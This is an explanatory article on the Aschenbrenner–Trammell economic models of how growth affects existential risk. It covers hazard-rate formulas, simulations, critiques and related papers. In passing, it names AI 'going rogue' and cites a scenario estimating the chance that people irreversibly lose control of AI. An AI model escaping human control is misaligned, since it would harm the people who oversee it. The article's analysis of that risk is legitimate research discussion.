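# "Existential Risk and Growth": Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster economic growth can make human survival more likely

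## The claim, the paper's versions and the essay for general readers

"Existential Risk and Growth" is a paper in economic theory about how economic growth affects the chance that humanity destroys itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft in 2019, when he was at Columbia University, and later rewrote it with the economist Philip Trammell. Aschenbrenner claims that faster growth can raise humanity's chance of survival, and that slowing down is probably not the careful choice. The familiar worry about growth is that the technological progress driving it has also produced nuclear weapons and may one day let someone engineer a pathogen that kills everybody.

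Aschenbrenner argues that a society that stops growing keeps the weapons, laboratories and emissions it already has, and faces whatever risk they carry every year indefinitely. If it keeps growing, it may face a higher risk for a while, but its people also get richer. Richer people will give up more consumption for safety, because one more purchase adds little to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Once they spend enough on safety, the yearly risk falls, and faster growth makes this happen sooner.

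Aschenbrenner's argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) doesn't require anyone to care about the distant future. He starts from the observation that most people don't care much about it, and asks what impatient people would do about existential risks as their incomes rise.

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

In the rewritten *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The 2019 draft expressed the same idea as utility, the economist's measure of welfare, falling to zero forever. This is exactly right for extinction, and Aschenbrenner thought it a fair approximation for a war that sends the survivors permanently back to the Stone Age. He left out the slow, irreversible spread of global authoritarianism, which some writers also worry about, because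 he wanted to study only disasters that kill most people or leave them with lives worth roughly nothing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also exclude natural disasters, citing an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year.

The hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe that human activity causes. Draw it as a curve over time, and the area under the curve, out to the end of time, is the cumulative risk. The survival probability is the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens, and it follows directly:

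survival probability = e^(−cumulative risk)

Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.1% a year. Over 100 years the area is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is about 0.90, so humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Over 1,000 years the area is 1 and the chance is 37%. Over 10,000 years the area is 10 and the chance is about one in 22,000. At any constant rate above zero, the area grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero, though more slowly if the rate is lower.

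If the hazard rate starts at the same 0.1% but shrinks by 1% of itself each year, the area under its curve for all future time is about 0.1. Humanity then has roughly a 90% chance of never destroying itself. But the hazard rate has to fall fast enough. If it only halves every time the elapsed time doubles, it still approaches zero, but the area under the curve is infinite, so catastrophe is still certain.

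The mathematical case against stagnation rests on that contrast. If technology stopped advancing for good, the hazard rate would stay at some positive number. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisations again. If the shock kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

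The claim is about faster growth overall, with every technology arriving sooner by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that being selective may work better, and that supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer, for example, may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

### Where the idea comes from

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit both suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a temporary period in which it can already destroy itself but hasn't yet made itself safe. If the hazard rate is high today, humanity can have a long future only if the rate falls, but that isn't evidence that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's 2022 complaint that writers had mostly asserted the hypothesis without much defence.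 Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason why the danger might pass.

Aschenbrenner took the shape of the curve from environmental economics. In the 1950s Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops, and economists later named a similar pattern in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve. Nancy Stokey showed in 1998 that this pattern follows if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer, so that at some level of income they prefer cleaner air to more goods. Her result couldn't be applied unchanged to existential risk, because pollution makes life worse but an existential catastrophe ends it.

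Aschenbrenner's argument draws on work on the value of life. Robert Hall and Charles Jones found in 2007 that, for a large class of ordinary preferences, as people's consumption grows, they gain relatively more from extra days of life and less from consuming more on any given day. Jones extended this to a whole economy in 2016, showing that a society may give up some growth in consumption for the sake of safety. In Jones's model, the danger is individual mortality, and spending on lifesaving goods reduces it. In Aschenbrenner's model, the danger threatens everybody at once, and consumption itself creates it, because producing more can mean more emissions or more hazardous biotechnology. The 2024 version uses the term "existential risk Kuznets curve" for the claim that the hazard rate first rises and then falls as such a society gets richer.

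### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 version

The first public draft is dated 2 September 2019 and labelled "Version 0.5". Aschenbrenner wrote it under Trammell's supervision as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. On 3 September he posted it, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The model in this draft has two sectors, one that makes consumption goods and one that makes safety goods, each with its own workers and scientists. Aschenbrenner ends the abstract by warning that humanity may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less.

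The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre, published the paper as its Working Paper 6-2020. The abstract of Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) no longer includes the warning but otherwise makes the case in almost the same words, including the claim that even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

Working Paper 13-2024 is a different paper under the old title, with Trammell as first author. In its model, technology now advances by itself, and a planner replaces the safety sector. The planner, an imagined single decision maker, chooses how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate. Thorstad had criticised the earlier model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they believe the new one withstands his criticism. Aschenbrenner's affiliations by this time included the firm Situational Awareness LP. He and Trammell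 also prepared slides on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) for a session on policy for transformative AI at the American economists' annual meeting in January 2025.

In the version of *Existential Risk and Growth* dated 23 December 2025, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab lists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead look for the growth rate at which risk is lowest. They write in the abstract that this rate is typically positive and possibly high, and that below it there is no tradeoff between consumption and safety. This claim is more careful than the 2019 one because it allows that growth can be too fast.

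### "Securing posterity"

In October 2020, Aschenbrenner presented the argument to general readers in "Securing posterity", an essay in the second issue of the online magazine *Works in Progress*. He introduced the essay on his blog, For Our Posterity, in a post called *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, which links to the essay and the paper and reprints a passage from the essay.

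The passage begins with dangers that have multiplied in recent decades: the worst cases of climate change, an engineered pathogen that spreads silently before it kills, and artificial intelligence that goes rogue. It then turns to people who conclude that growth should stop, such as Greta Thunberg, who had denounced "fairy tales of eternal economic growth" at the United Nations. Aschenbrenner argues instead that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", though he concedes that faster growth could increase risk at first.

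Aschenbrenner's example of a danger overcome is smallpox, which humanity conquered through innovation and growing wealth. Smallpox was a natural disease that had killed people for centuries before modern growth began, so its defeat is good evidence that richer and more inventive societies can remove an old threat to life. But the theory also requires these societies to reduce threats that their own growth has created, and the defeat of smallpox is not evidence that they can.

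Aschenbrenner also illustrates how much people will sacrifice for safety by comparing the influenza pandemic of 1918 with Covid-19, in a passage quoted in the reader's review *Book Review: Existential Risk and Growth*. American restrictions in 1918 were milder and lasted about a month on average, although that influenza was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. In 2020, Americans put much of life on hold. He attributes the difference to wealth, arguing that richer people value life more and so sacrifice more to protect it. That may be part of the explanation, but much besides income changed over the century. A commenter under the review pointed out that Australia, New Zealand and China all suppressed Covid-19 early on without vaccines. China was far poorer than the United States, so income can't be the full explanation.

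Near its end, the essay suggests that the best way to reduce existential risk may be to relieve poverty, so that more people are well enough off to care about safety. A blogger reproduced this passage in *Those concerned for posterity should respond with a unified voice* (2020). Some effective altruists try to persuade people to care more about the very long run, which in economic terms means lowering their discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight in their decisions. Aschenbrenner calculates that doubling people's consumption might do about as much for their concern about existential risk as lowering their discount rate from 2% to 1.4%. That reduction would move the point at which welfare counts half as much as it does today from 35 years away to about 50. This comparison comes from his model and covers only how much people *want* safety. If they got richer through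 growth, there would also be more dangerous production to guard against.

He also warned that concern about catastrophe can backfire. In his model, faster growth took several hundred years to reduce overall risk, so people who worry mainly about themselves might slow growth, making their own generation safer and later ones less safe. He thought the United States was already doing something similar by applying the precautionary principle too zealously, and he blamed Food and Drug Administration regulation for the country's failure to detect the coronavirus when it arrived in February 2020. He wrote that people who care about posterity should answer "we choose growth" when faced with a choice between risky innovation and comfortable stagnation.

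The hopeful half of the argument depends on rich people demanding more safety, but the excessive caution that Aschenbrenner complains about is also a demand for safety by rich people. Wealth helps only if the money and the rules it pays for address the dangers that could end civilisation.

### Early reactions

The economics blog Marginal Revolution promoted the work from the start. Its post *Existential risk and growth* (2019) said "Bravo!" to the first draft, praised its 44 pages of text and 40 pages of proofs, and repeated a rumour that the author was about 17. The blog recommended the *Works in Progress* essay a year later in *Stagnation is the real risk*, and announced the December 2025 version in another post titled *Existential Risk and Growth* with the single comment "Self-recommending". In July 2021 Max Roser, founder of the statistics site Our World in Data, wrote on Twitter that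 Aschenbrenner had summarised his "famous paper" in a very readable essay.

Some admirers went further than the paper does. Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), told business executives that only speed reduces exposure to danger. Yet he also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as allowing that faster growth adds to the danger from new experiments if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. They add that the safest growth rate may then have an upper limit.

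On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called riceissa doubted that stopping growth would leave the hazard rate unchanged. If nobody invents new dangerous technologies, riceissa suggested, the rate should drop close to zero. Trammell replied under Aschenbrenner's post that part of the hazard does come from experiments that might go wrong, which the model ignores for simplicity. He guessed that most of the current hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the rate were 1% per century, halting growth might lower it to 0.8%. He offered these numbers as an illustration, and the answer to riceissa's objection depends heavily on them. It also depends on when growth stops, as riceissa noted, because stopping before a dangerous invention is very different from stopping just after it.

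A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about the essay, raised the related possibility that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. Over infinite time the formula rules this out, because any constant hazard is eventually fatal, but over shorter periods the commenter has a point. If stagnation froze the hazard rate at 0.01% a year, and growth brought a one-in-two chance of catastrophe within a century or so, followed by lasting safety, then once the peak had passed, humanity would be more likely to be alive under stagnation until about 7,000 years from now, and under growth only after that.

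## Why risk would rise and then fall as societies grow richer

Growing wealth makes the world safer only if people want more safety as their incomes rise, and the safety they buy lowers the danger faster than economic growth adds to it. Aschenbrenner's first model quantifies these conditions.

### Consumption goods and safety goods

In Aschenbrenner's two-sector model of 2019, safety goods are anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as pollution control, non-proliferation treaties and laboratory protection that stops an engineered virus from escaping. Scientists in both sectors invent new varieties of goods, which make the workers more productive. Society decides how many people become scientists and how to divide scientists and workers between the sectors.

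The hazard rate depends on what the two sectors produce:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is the total quantity of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the general level of danger. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate, and β how strongly safety goods lower it. Jones had used spending per person, but Aschenbrenner uses totals because the climate responds to all the carbon that people emit, regardless of population size. Similarly, the chance that a superbug escapes depends on the total amount of hazardous biotechnology.

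Because the formula uses totals, the size of the economy matters. If consumption and safety goods grow in the same proportion, the change in the hazard rate depends on ε − β, which Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect. In his simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both kinds of goods multiplies the hazard rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. To keep the hazard rate constant when consumption doubles, a society needs 2^(0.4/0.3) times as many safety goods, or about 2.5 times. A society that keeps the same share of its people in safety work therefore becomes steadily more dangerous as it grows.

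### Why richer people buy more safety

People in the model do raise that share, because of the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1.5, doubling somebody's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to about 35% of what it was. Being alive doesn't lose value in this way. Aschenbrenner compares the two through the relative value of life, which is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption:

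relative value of life = ū · c^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

In this formula, c is consumption per person and ū is a constant, the level of welfare that a very rich life approaches. Aschenbrenner sets the ratio at 4 for the present. For example, a person who consumes $20,000 a year would value a year of life at $80,000. With γ at 1.5, the second term is −2, so the first must be 6. Doubling consumption multiplies the first term by the square root of 2, to about 8.5, and the ratio rises to about 6.5. The same person would then consume $40,000 a year and value a year of life at roughly $260,000, more than three times as much as before.

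How many workers then move to safety depends on p, the hazard rate multiplied by the relative value of all the life that people still expect, discounted to the present:

safety workers / consumption workers = β·p / (1 − ε·p)

In the simulation's present, about 5% of workers make safety goods, which corresponds to a p of roughly 0.16. If p doubled, the share would rise to about 10%. But p has a ceiling of 1/ε, which is 2.5 here, because at that level the added danger from making more consumption goods would outweigh the enjoyment they bring. As p approaches the ceiling, almost all workers end up making safety goods. The value of life keeps rising with consumption, so the hazard rate has to fall in proportion to keep p below the ceiling. With γ at 1.5, each doubling of consumption eventually cuts the hazard rate by about 29%.

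People with a lower rate of time preference would buy more safety at any given income, but the relative value of life rises with income whatever that rate is. The argument requires γ to be above 1. If γ is 0.5, for instance, the relative value of life levels off at 2 as people grow richer.

### When safety can keep up

If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even when the shares of workers and scientists in each sector stay fixed. The hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival, whatever the value of γ.

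If ε is moderately larger than β, keeping the shares of labour fixed leads to disaster, because the hazard rate grows with the economy. People who can change the shares will move labour into safety. If γ is above 1, they move it fast enough for the hazard rate to rise and then fall towards zero, a path called the existential risk Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or below, they move it too slowly, and catastrophe is still certain eventually.

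If ε is larger still, nothing that people do can save them. This happens when

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

The right-hand side measures how much population growth speeds up progress. In this model, more people means more scientists, who find more ideas, and everybody can use an idea once someone has found it. λ stands for how much extra research additional scientists produce, φ for how much existing ideas help in finding new ones, and α for how much new ideas add to output. If the whole term equals 0.5, a population that grows by 1% a year can raise its output per person by 0.5% a year in the long run.

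Suppose that nearly everyone works on safety. Better technology gives them 0.5% more safety goods per person each year, which lowers the hazard rate by β times 0.5%. But population growth also increases total consumption and total safety at the same rate, which raises the hazard rate by (ε − β) times 1%. If the increase exceeds the reduction, the hazard rate keeps growing. Halting population growth would only hold the hazard rate steady, because safety technology would stop improving too. People could contain the danger by consuming less each year, but eventually they would be so miserable that they would rather be dead. Aschenbrenner compares this world to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in a universe that should have many.

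### The evidence on which case is ours

Aschenbrenner infers from history that ε is larger than β. World output has grown manyfold in a century, and technological danger arguably has too, since nuclear winter, catastrophic climate change and engineered pandemics are all new threats. If the share of output that societies spend on safety didn't fall, his formula allows output and danger to rise together only when ε exceeds β. He found no good data on that share, but he reasons that it must have risen, because people spent practically nothing on preventing existential catastrophe a century or two ago.

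This argument is reasonable, but it assumes the formula is right, and nobody has measured either the hazard rate or the spending. It also can't show how much larger ε is than β, which determines whether humanity has a chance of surviving or catastrophe is certain. For αλ/(1 − φ), Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 from Jones and the economist Paul Romer. He thinks the low end may be more realistic because newer work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that returns to research diminish sharply. If the value is 0.5 and β is 0.3, catastrophe becomes certain once ε exceeds 0.45, and the simulation sets ε at 0.4.

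Aschenbrenner admits that the hopeless case "appears surprisingly possible", though he dropped the warning about it from the abstract in 2020. He sets it aside partly because he judges the milder case more likely, and partly because no action could make a difference if the hopeless case were true. The second reason is a good one for acting as if there were hope, but it isn't evidence that there is any.

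The evidence on γ is better. Aschenbrenner cites studies of asset prices, labour supply and saving, most of which put γ above 1. But these studies describe how people respond to ordinary differences in income and risk, so applying their results to human extinction and to societies many times richer than ours is a long extrapolation.

### A 19.3% chance of survival

For his simulation, Aschenbrenner sets γ at 1.5, the rate of time preference at 2% and population growth at 1% a year. He picks the remaining values so that one year in the simulation resembles the present, with consumption per person growing by about 1% and a hazard rate of about 0.1%. He took the 0.1% from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, where it was also an assumption. He describes the simulation as an illustration because many of the parameters lack good information.

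In this run, the hazard rate is still rising today, peaks centuries from now, and then declines. People move workers into safety work before they move scientists, so safety technology starts to improve faster only after a delay. Someone looking only at the few hundred years around the present would see the hazard rate rise but not fall, and Aschenbrenner concedes that this makes the prediction hard to test.

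In the 2019 draft, humanity's probability of surviving from today onwards is 19.3%. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.65, equal to 1,650 years at today's assumed rate of 0.1% a year. The survival probability depends heavily on that assumed rate. If the hazard were half as high at every date, the probability would be 44%, and if it were twice as high, it would be below 4%.

Humanity's survival also depends on how fast the hazard rate eventually falls. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, describes a "pivot to safety", in which an increasingly wealthy society shifts resources and accepts slower economic growth for a better chance of surviving. He also stresses that a larger economy in Aschenbrenner's model carries more risk per year, all else equal, so safety efforts must offset a danger that grows with the economy.

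In Aschenbrenner's long-run formulas, people give up most of their potential consumption growth for safety. With the simulation's exponents and αλ/(1 − φ) at 2, consumption per person could grow by 2% a year, but people choose about 0.56%, and the hazard rate falls by about 0.28% a year. With αλ/(1 − φ) at 0.5, consumption grows by less than 0.06% a year and the hazard rate falls by less than 0.03%. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 70% chance of survival with the faster decline and about 3% with the slower one. Both outcomes belong to the hopeful case, so survival could be unlikely even if we are in it.

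### Thorstad's objection

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) restates the 2020 version of the model, which has the same two sectors and hazard formula. Thorstad calls it "probably the best argument" for believing that the danger will pass, but he isn't persuaded.

He cares how soon the danger would pass because the value of reducing risk now depends on it. If humanity faced a 20% risk of catastrophe in every century, its expected future would be worth only about four centuries of human existence, so lowering this century's risk would gain little. If the 20% risk instead lasted two centuries and then dropped to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would be worth about 16 centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth less than half a century. So even a real existential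 risk Kuznets curve would do little to support the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, unless risk began to fall soon.

Thorstad mainly objects to the use of consumption, C, in the hazard formula. Consumption drives climate change, but the people most worried about extinction fear rogue artificial intelligence and sophisticated bioterrorism much more. Those dangers grow with advances in machine learning and in the ability to synthesise and analyse biological material. A country could double its spending on restaurant meals without increasing either danger.

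Aschenbrenner's choice to measure danger by production has some merit, because knowledge harms nobody until someone builds something with it. Production is a fair measure of the danger from nuclear arsenals, which take factories and large budgets, but a poor one for an engineered pathogen if a few people with modest equipment could make it.

Thorstad points out that replacing consumption with technology in the formula isn't a simple repair. Technology is an input to production in the model and consumption is an output, so there is no reason to expect Aschenbrenner's proofs to carry over. Safety also depends on technology, and more labour may achieve little if the necessary technology doesn't exist. Developing that technology can itself be dangerous. Thorstad's example is asteroids, which nobody can reliably stop with today's methods, however many people work on it. Yet the philosopher Toby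 Ord, among those most worried about existential risk, advises against research on deflecting them, because the technology could also send an asteroid *towards* Earth. Asteroid impacts are a natural risk and so fall outside Aschenbrenner's model, but any safety research that also creates new means of destruction would have the same problem.

Thorstad kept these objections in *High risk, low reward*, the version he prepared for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. In it, he also doubts that real governments would spend as wisely as the model assumes.

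### The 2024 model as a reply

In the 2024 model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology itself is the source of danger:

δ = δ̄ · A^a · x^b

A now stands for the overall level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. It grows at a steady rate that the planner can't change. The planner chooses only x, the share of possible consumption that society keeps, so actual consumption is A times x. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on it directly or by forgoing income when it bans dangerous production processes.

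Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a is above zero, so better technology always raises the hazard rate if policy doesn't change. They also assume that b is larger than a. In their example, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and society goes on consuming everything it can, the hazard rate doubles. If society instead holds its consumption at the old level, x falls to one half and the hazard rate halves. Society can also keep the hazard rate unchanged and consume about 41% more than before. If b were no larger than a, society could lower the hazard rate only by consuming less and less, and it would have to let consumption fall to zero to avoid catastrophe.

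Early on, people are poor, so they value extra consumption highly and the future is worth relatively little. The planner therefore sets x at 1, giving up no consumption, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of possible consumption. The best policy balances the welfare from consuming 1% more against the harm from the extra risk, which depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation. With γ above 1, the welfare from another 1% of consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of civilisation levels off, so the hazard rate must fall too. With γ below 1, the welfare gain and the value of civilisation grow together, and the hazard rate settles at a constant. With γ at exactly 1, the hazard rate falls, but too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite. Survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1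 and b is larger than a.

The example again uses a γ of 1.5, a relative value of life of 4 today and a present hazard rate of about 0.1%. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The hazard rate begins to fall around 2049, eventually by 0.4% a year, and the chance of survival from today is about 65%. The improvement on 19.3% comes from the choice of parameters, not from new evidence about the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a, b and δ̄ partly so that the hazard rate would start to fall early and the change would be easy to see on a graph. In the 2019 simulation, the fall began centuries from now. Their planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate starts to fall, which they admit is unappealing. They show that a small change to the formula would let spending start while the hazard rate is still rising, without affecting the long run.

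Thorstad's complaint about consumption doesn't apply to this model, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. The curve still rises and then falls. This holds even if the danger comes from introducing new technologies, provided b is large enough to outweigh that extra risk too.

Thorstad's doubt about whether people can buy safety is harder to answer, because the formula assumes that they can. With b at 2, giving up half of possible consumption removes three quarters of the hazard at any level of technology, and giving up more can bring it as close to zero as the planner likes. That may be true of emissions or reactors, but it is much less obvious for a pathogen that a small group could make in secret, where safety might depend on a vaccine or a detector that nobody has invented. Thorstad also suggested that slowing technology might reduce risk more than cutting consumption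 would, but the planner in this model can't slow technology, only decline to use it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate a or b from any record of real dangers. They justify making b larger than a by arguing that otherwise growth could have no effect on survival. Aschenbrenner set aside the hopeless case for the same reason in 2019. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they list technological solutions as a way progress can lower risk, separate from people's growing willingness to pay for safety. This partly answers Thorstad's point that labour and money are sometimes useless until somebody invents the right thing. His worry about inventions that both protect and threaten remains, and how much those inventions matter depends on the particular technologies.

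## Why faster growth would lower the total risk

A society's chance of survival depends on the whole area under the hazard curve. If the hazard rate will rise and then fall, faster growth makes it rise sooner, which by itself seems like a reason to slow down. But the society is still more likely to survive if faster growth shrinks the area under the later part of the curve by more than it enlarges the area under the early part.

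### Thirty years of faster growth

Aschenbrenner tested this in the 2019 model by letting the population grow by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years around the present. Population drives growth in that model, and he used the faster population growth to represent anything that permanently raises output, such as better education or more research. The change raises the probability of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. Cumulative risk falls from about 1.65 to 1.57, a reduction equal to 75 years of risk at the assumed present rate of 0.1% a year.

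At first, the extra growth makes the world more dangerous through the scale effect. But people also move into safety work earlier, so the hazard rate starts to fall sooner. Aschenbrenner remarks that an observer at the time, or even hundreds of years later, would see only the increase and conclude that faster growth had raised existential risk.

The growth also has to last. In another simulation, the population grows by 2% a year for 40 years and then stays level for 40, so it ends up at the size it would have reached anyway. The hazard rate rises during the boom, and people are no richer afterwards, so nothing offsets the added risk. The probability of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points. A slump followed by a full recovery makes survival more likely. This fits poorly with the abstract's claim that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, a claim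 that holds in the model only if society never catches up.

### Growth against patience

Aschenbrenner's comparison between making people richer and making them more patient comes from the same 2019 model. Once people are fairly well off and the hazard rate is well below the rate of time preference ρ, their concern for safety is roughly proportional to

c^(γ−1) / ρ

where c is consumption per person. If γ is 2, doubling consumption doubles their concern for safety, and so does cutting ρ from 2% to 1%. The result depends heavily on γ. At 1.1, doubling consumption does no more than cutting ρ to 1.87%, while at 4 it does as much as cutting ρ to 0.25%.

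The formula understates how much growth raises concern for safety among people who aren't yet rich. With γ at 1.5, it implies that doubling consumption raises this concern by 41%, but in the simulation's present, doubling consumption raises the relative value of life by about 62%, from 4 to 6.5. But consumption that grows by 1% a year takes 70 years to double. Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how far persuasion could lower ρ in that time, so the comparison doesn't show whether an altruist should work on growth or persuasion.

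### Less time at each level of technology

The 2024 version opens with a simpler argument that doesn't depend on what people want. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and that technology passes through every level once on its way up. Cumulative risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

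cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) · (1 / speed at A) dA

If technology moves twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level and faces half the risk there.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then one with 0.3%, then another with 0.1%, after which it is safe. If each stage takes 100 years, cumulative risk is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. At twice the speed, cumulative risk is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78%. At the higher speed, people who live between years 50 and 100 face three times the hazard rate they would face at the lower speed, because they have already reached the most dangerous stage. But that stage ends in year 100, which is when it would start at the lower speed.

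If the hazard rate never falls fast enough, cumulative risk is infinite, and catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make cumulative risk finite. In the 2024 example, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to A^(−0.2), where A is the level of technology, so survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology improved by the same absolute amount every year, catastrophe would be certain.

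Faster growth has another benefit when a planner chooses safety policy. If the planner expects faster growth, the future is worth more, so the planner has reason to give up more consumption to protect it, even before the extra growth arrives. All this assumes that safety policy keeps up with technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate what would happen if technology leapt ahead today by ten years' worth of growth, which at 2% a year multiplies it by about 1.22. The leap cuts the next ten years out of the hazard curve. In those years the hazard rate would have started at 0.1% and grown by 2% a year, so cumulative risk falls by

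0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

This multiplies the survival probability by 1.011 and raises it from 65% to about 65.7%.

The leap improves humanity's chance of survival only in the long run. Immediately after the leap, the hazard rate is 22% higher than it would have been. In the example, the leap lowers humanity's chance of surviving to any given date in roughly the next hundred years by up to about half a percentage point. Someone who cares only about people alive in this century would reject the leap.

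### Whether it is safe to stand still

The argument so far concerns state risk, the risk a technology poses for as long as it exists. Waiting adds to this risk only if the technology we already have is dangerous, and some forum critics doubt that it is dangerous enough to matter.

Today's hazard rate can be much lower than the risk over the coming century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the latter at one in six, an estimate that the Australian minister Andrew Leigh quotes in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). But Ord attributes most of that risk to technologies still to come. In Trammell's illustration for riceissa, stopping growth would leave a hazard rate of 0.8% per century. At that rate, the total risk would take about 2,300 years to reach one in six.

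This argument supports stopping permanently, but not delaying. On the same figures, a century's pause adds 0.8% to cumulative risk and leaves the same peak ahead, unless people use the time to lower it. A commenter under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* would rather not climb a high "risk mountain", but avoiding it would require a permanent stop.

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, also argues that a halt wouldn't be safe, because society would keep changing after technology stopped. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, didn't reduce the demand for electricity, so where they succeeded, people burned more coal. This is a good warning about blocking one technology while the economy keeps growing, but it is a weaker argument against stopping growth altogether, since the demand for power would then stop rising too.

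Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if γ is below 1, catastrophe is eventually certain with or without growth, and stopping growth can give humanity more time. With γ at 0.5 and the other values from the 2024 example, the hazard rate under continued growth would settle at 0.5% a year, which gives humanity about 200 years on average. Stopping growth now would hold the rate at today's 0.1%, which gives about 1,000 years.

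### Risk from developing new technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where any new ball might destroy the civilisation that draws it. This is called transition risk. It comes from developing or introducing new technology, so a society that stops doing so is safe from it.

Charles Jones used the same idea in what he called a "Russian roulette" model in 2016, and again in a 2024 paper on AI, "The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk". In both, each step forward carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, however quickly people take it. The total risk therefore depends on how many steps people take, just as ten rounds of Russian roulette are as dangerous in an hour as in a year.

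Jones asks how many rounds are worth playing. According to a summary in *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, he finds that people who strongly dislike risk should be very cautious about AI, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger. They might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer. The utility function in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft shows why wealth alone may not be enough. With γ at 1.5 and a relative value of life of 4, infinite consumption would make life only one and a half times as good as it is now, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable chance is one in five.

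Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where the extinction hazard rises with consumption. If γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. But Aschenbrenner also needs γ above 1 for growth to bring safety. The preferences that lead rich people to buy safety also make them unwilling to risk their lives to become richer. In Jones's model, a planner with such preferences eventually halts technological progress for good.

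Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to companies developing advanced AI. Slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the risk from each advance unchanged. In this model, delay helps only if the company uses it for safety research. In one scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The chance falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops at the original pace, and if safety research is productive enough. Gan based the scenario's numbers on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate how a pause could reduce risk but don't establish the size of the reduction.

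### When speed itself is dangerous

Steps taken close together may be more or less dangerous than the same steps taken one at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed without changing safety policy multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to reach any given level of development. The total risk of getting there is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

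| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |

Faster development lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Jones's models correspond to a ζ of 1.

Haste could add to the danger. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Going slower now keeps open the option of stopping later if people learn that the next step is too dangerous. A society that rushes has less time to learn this, which would have much the same effect as a ζ above 1.

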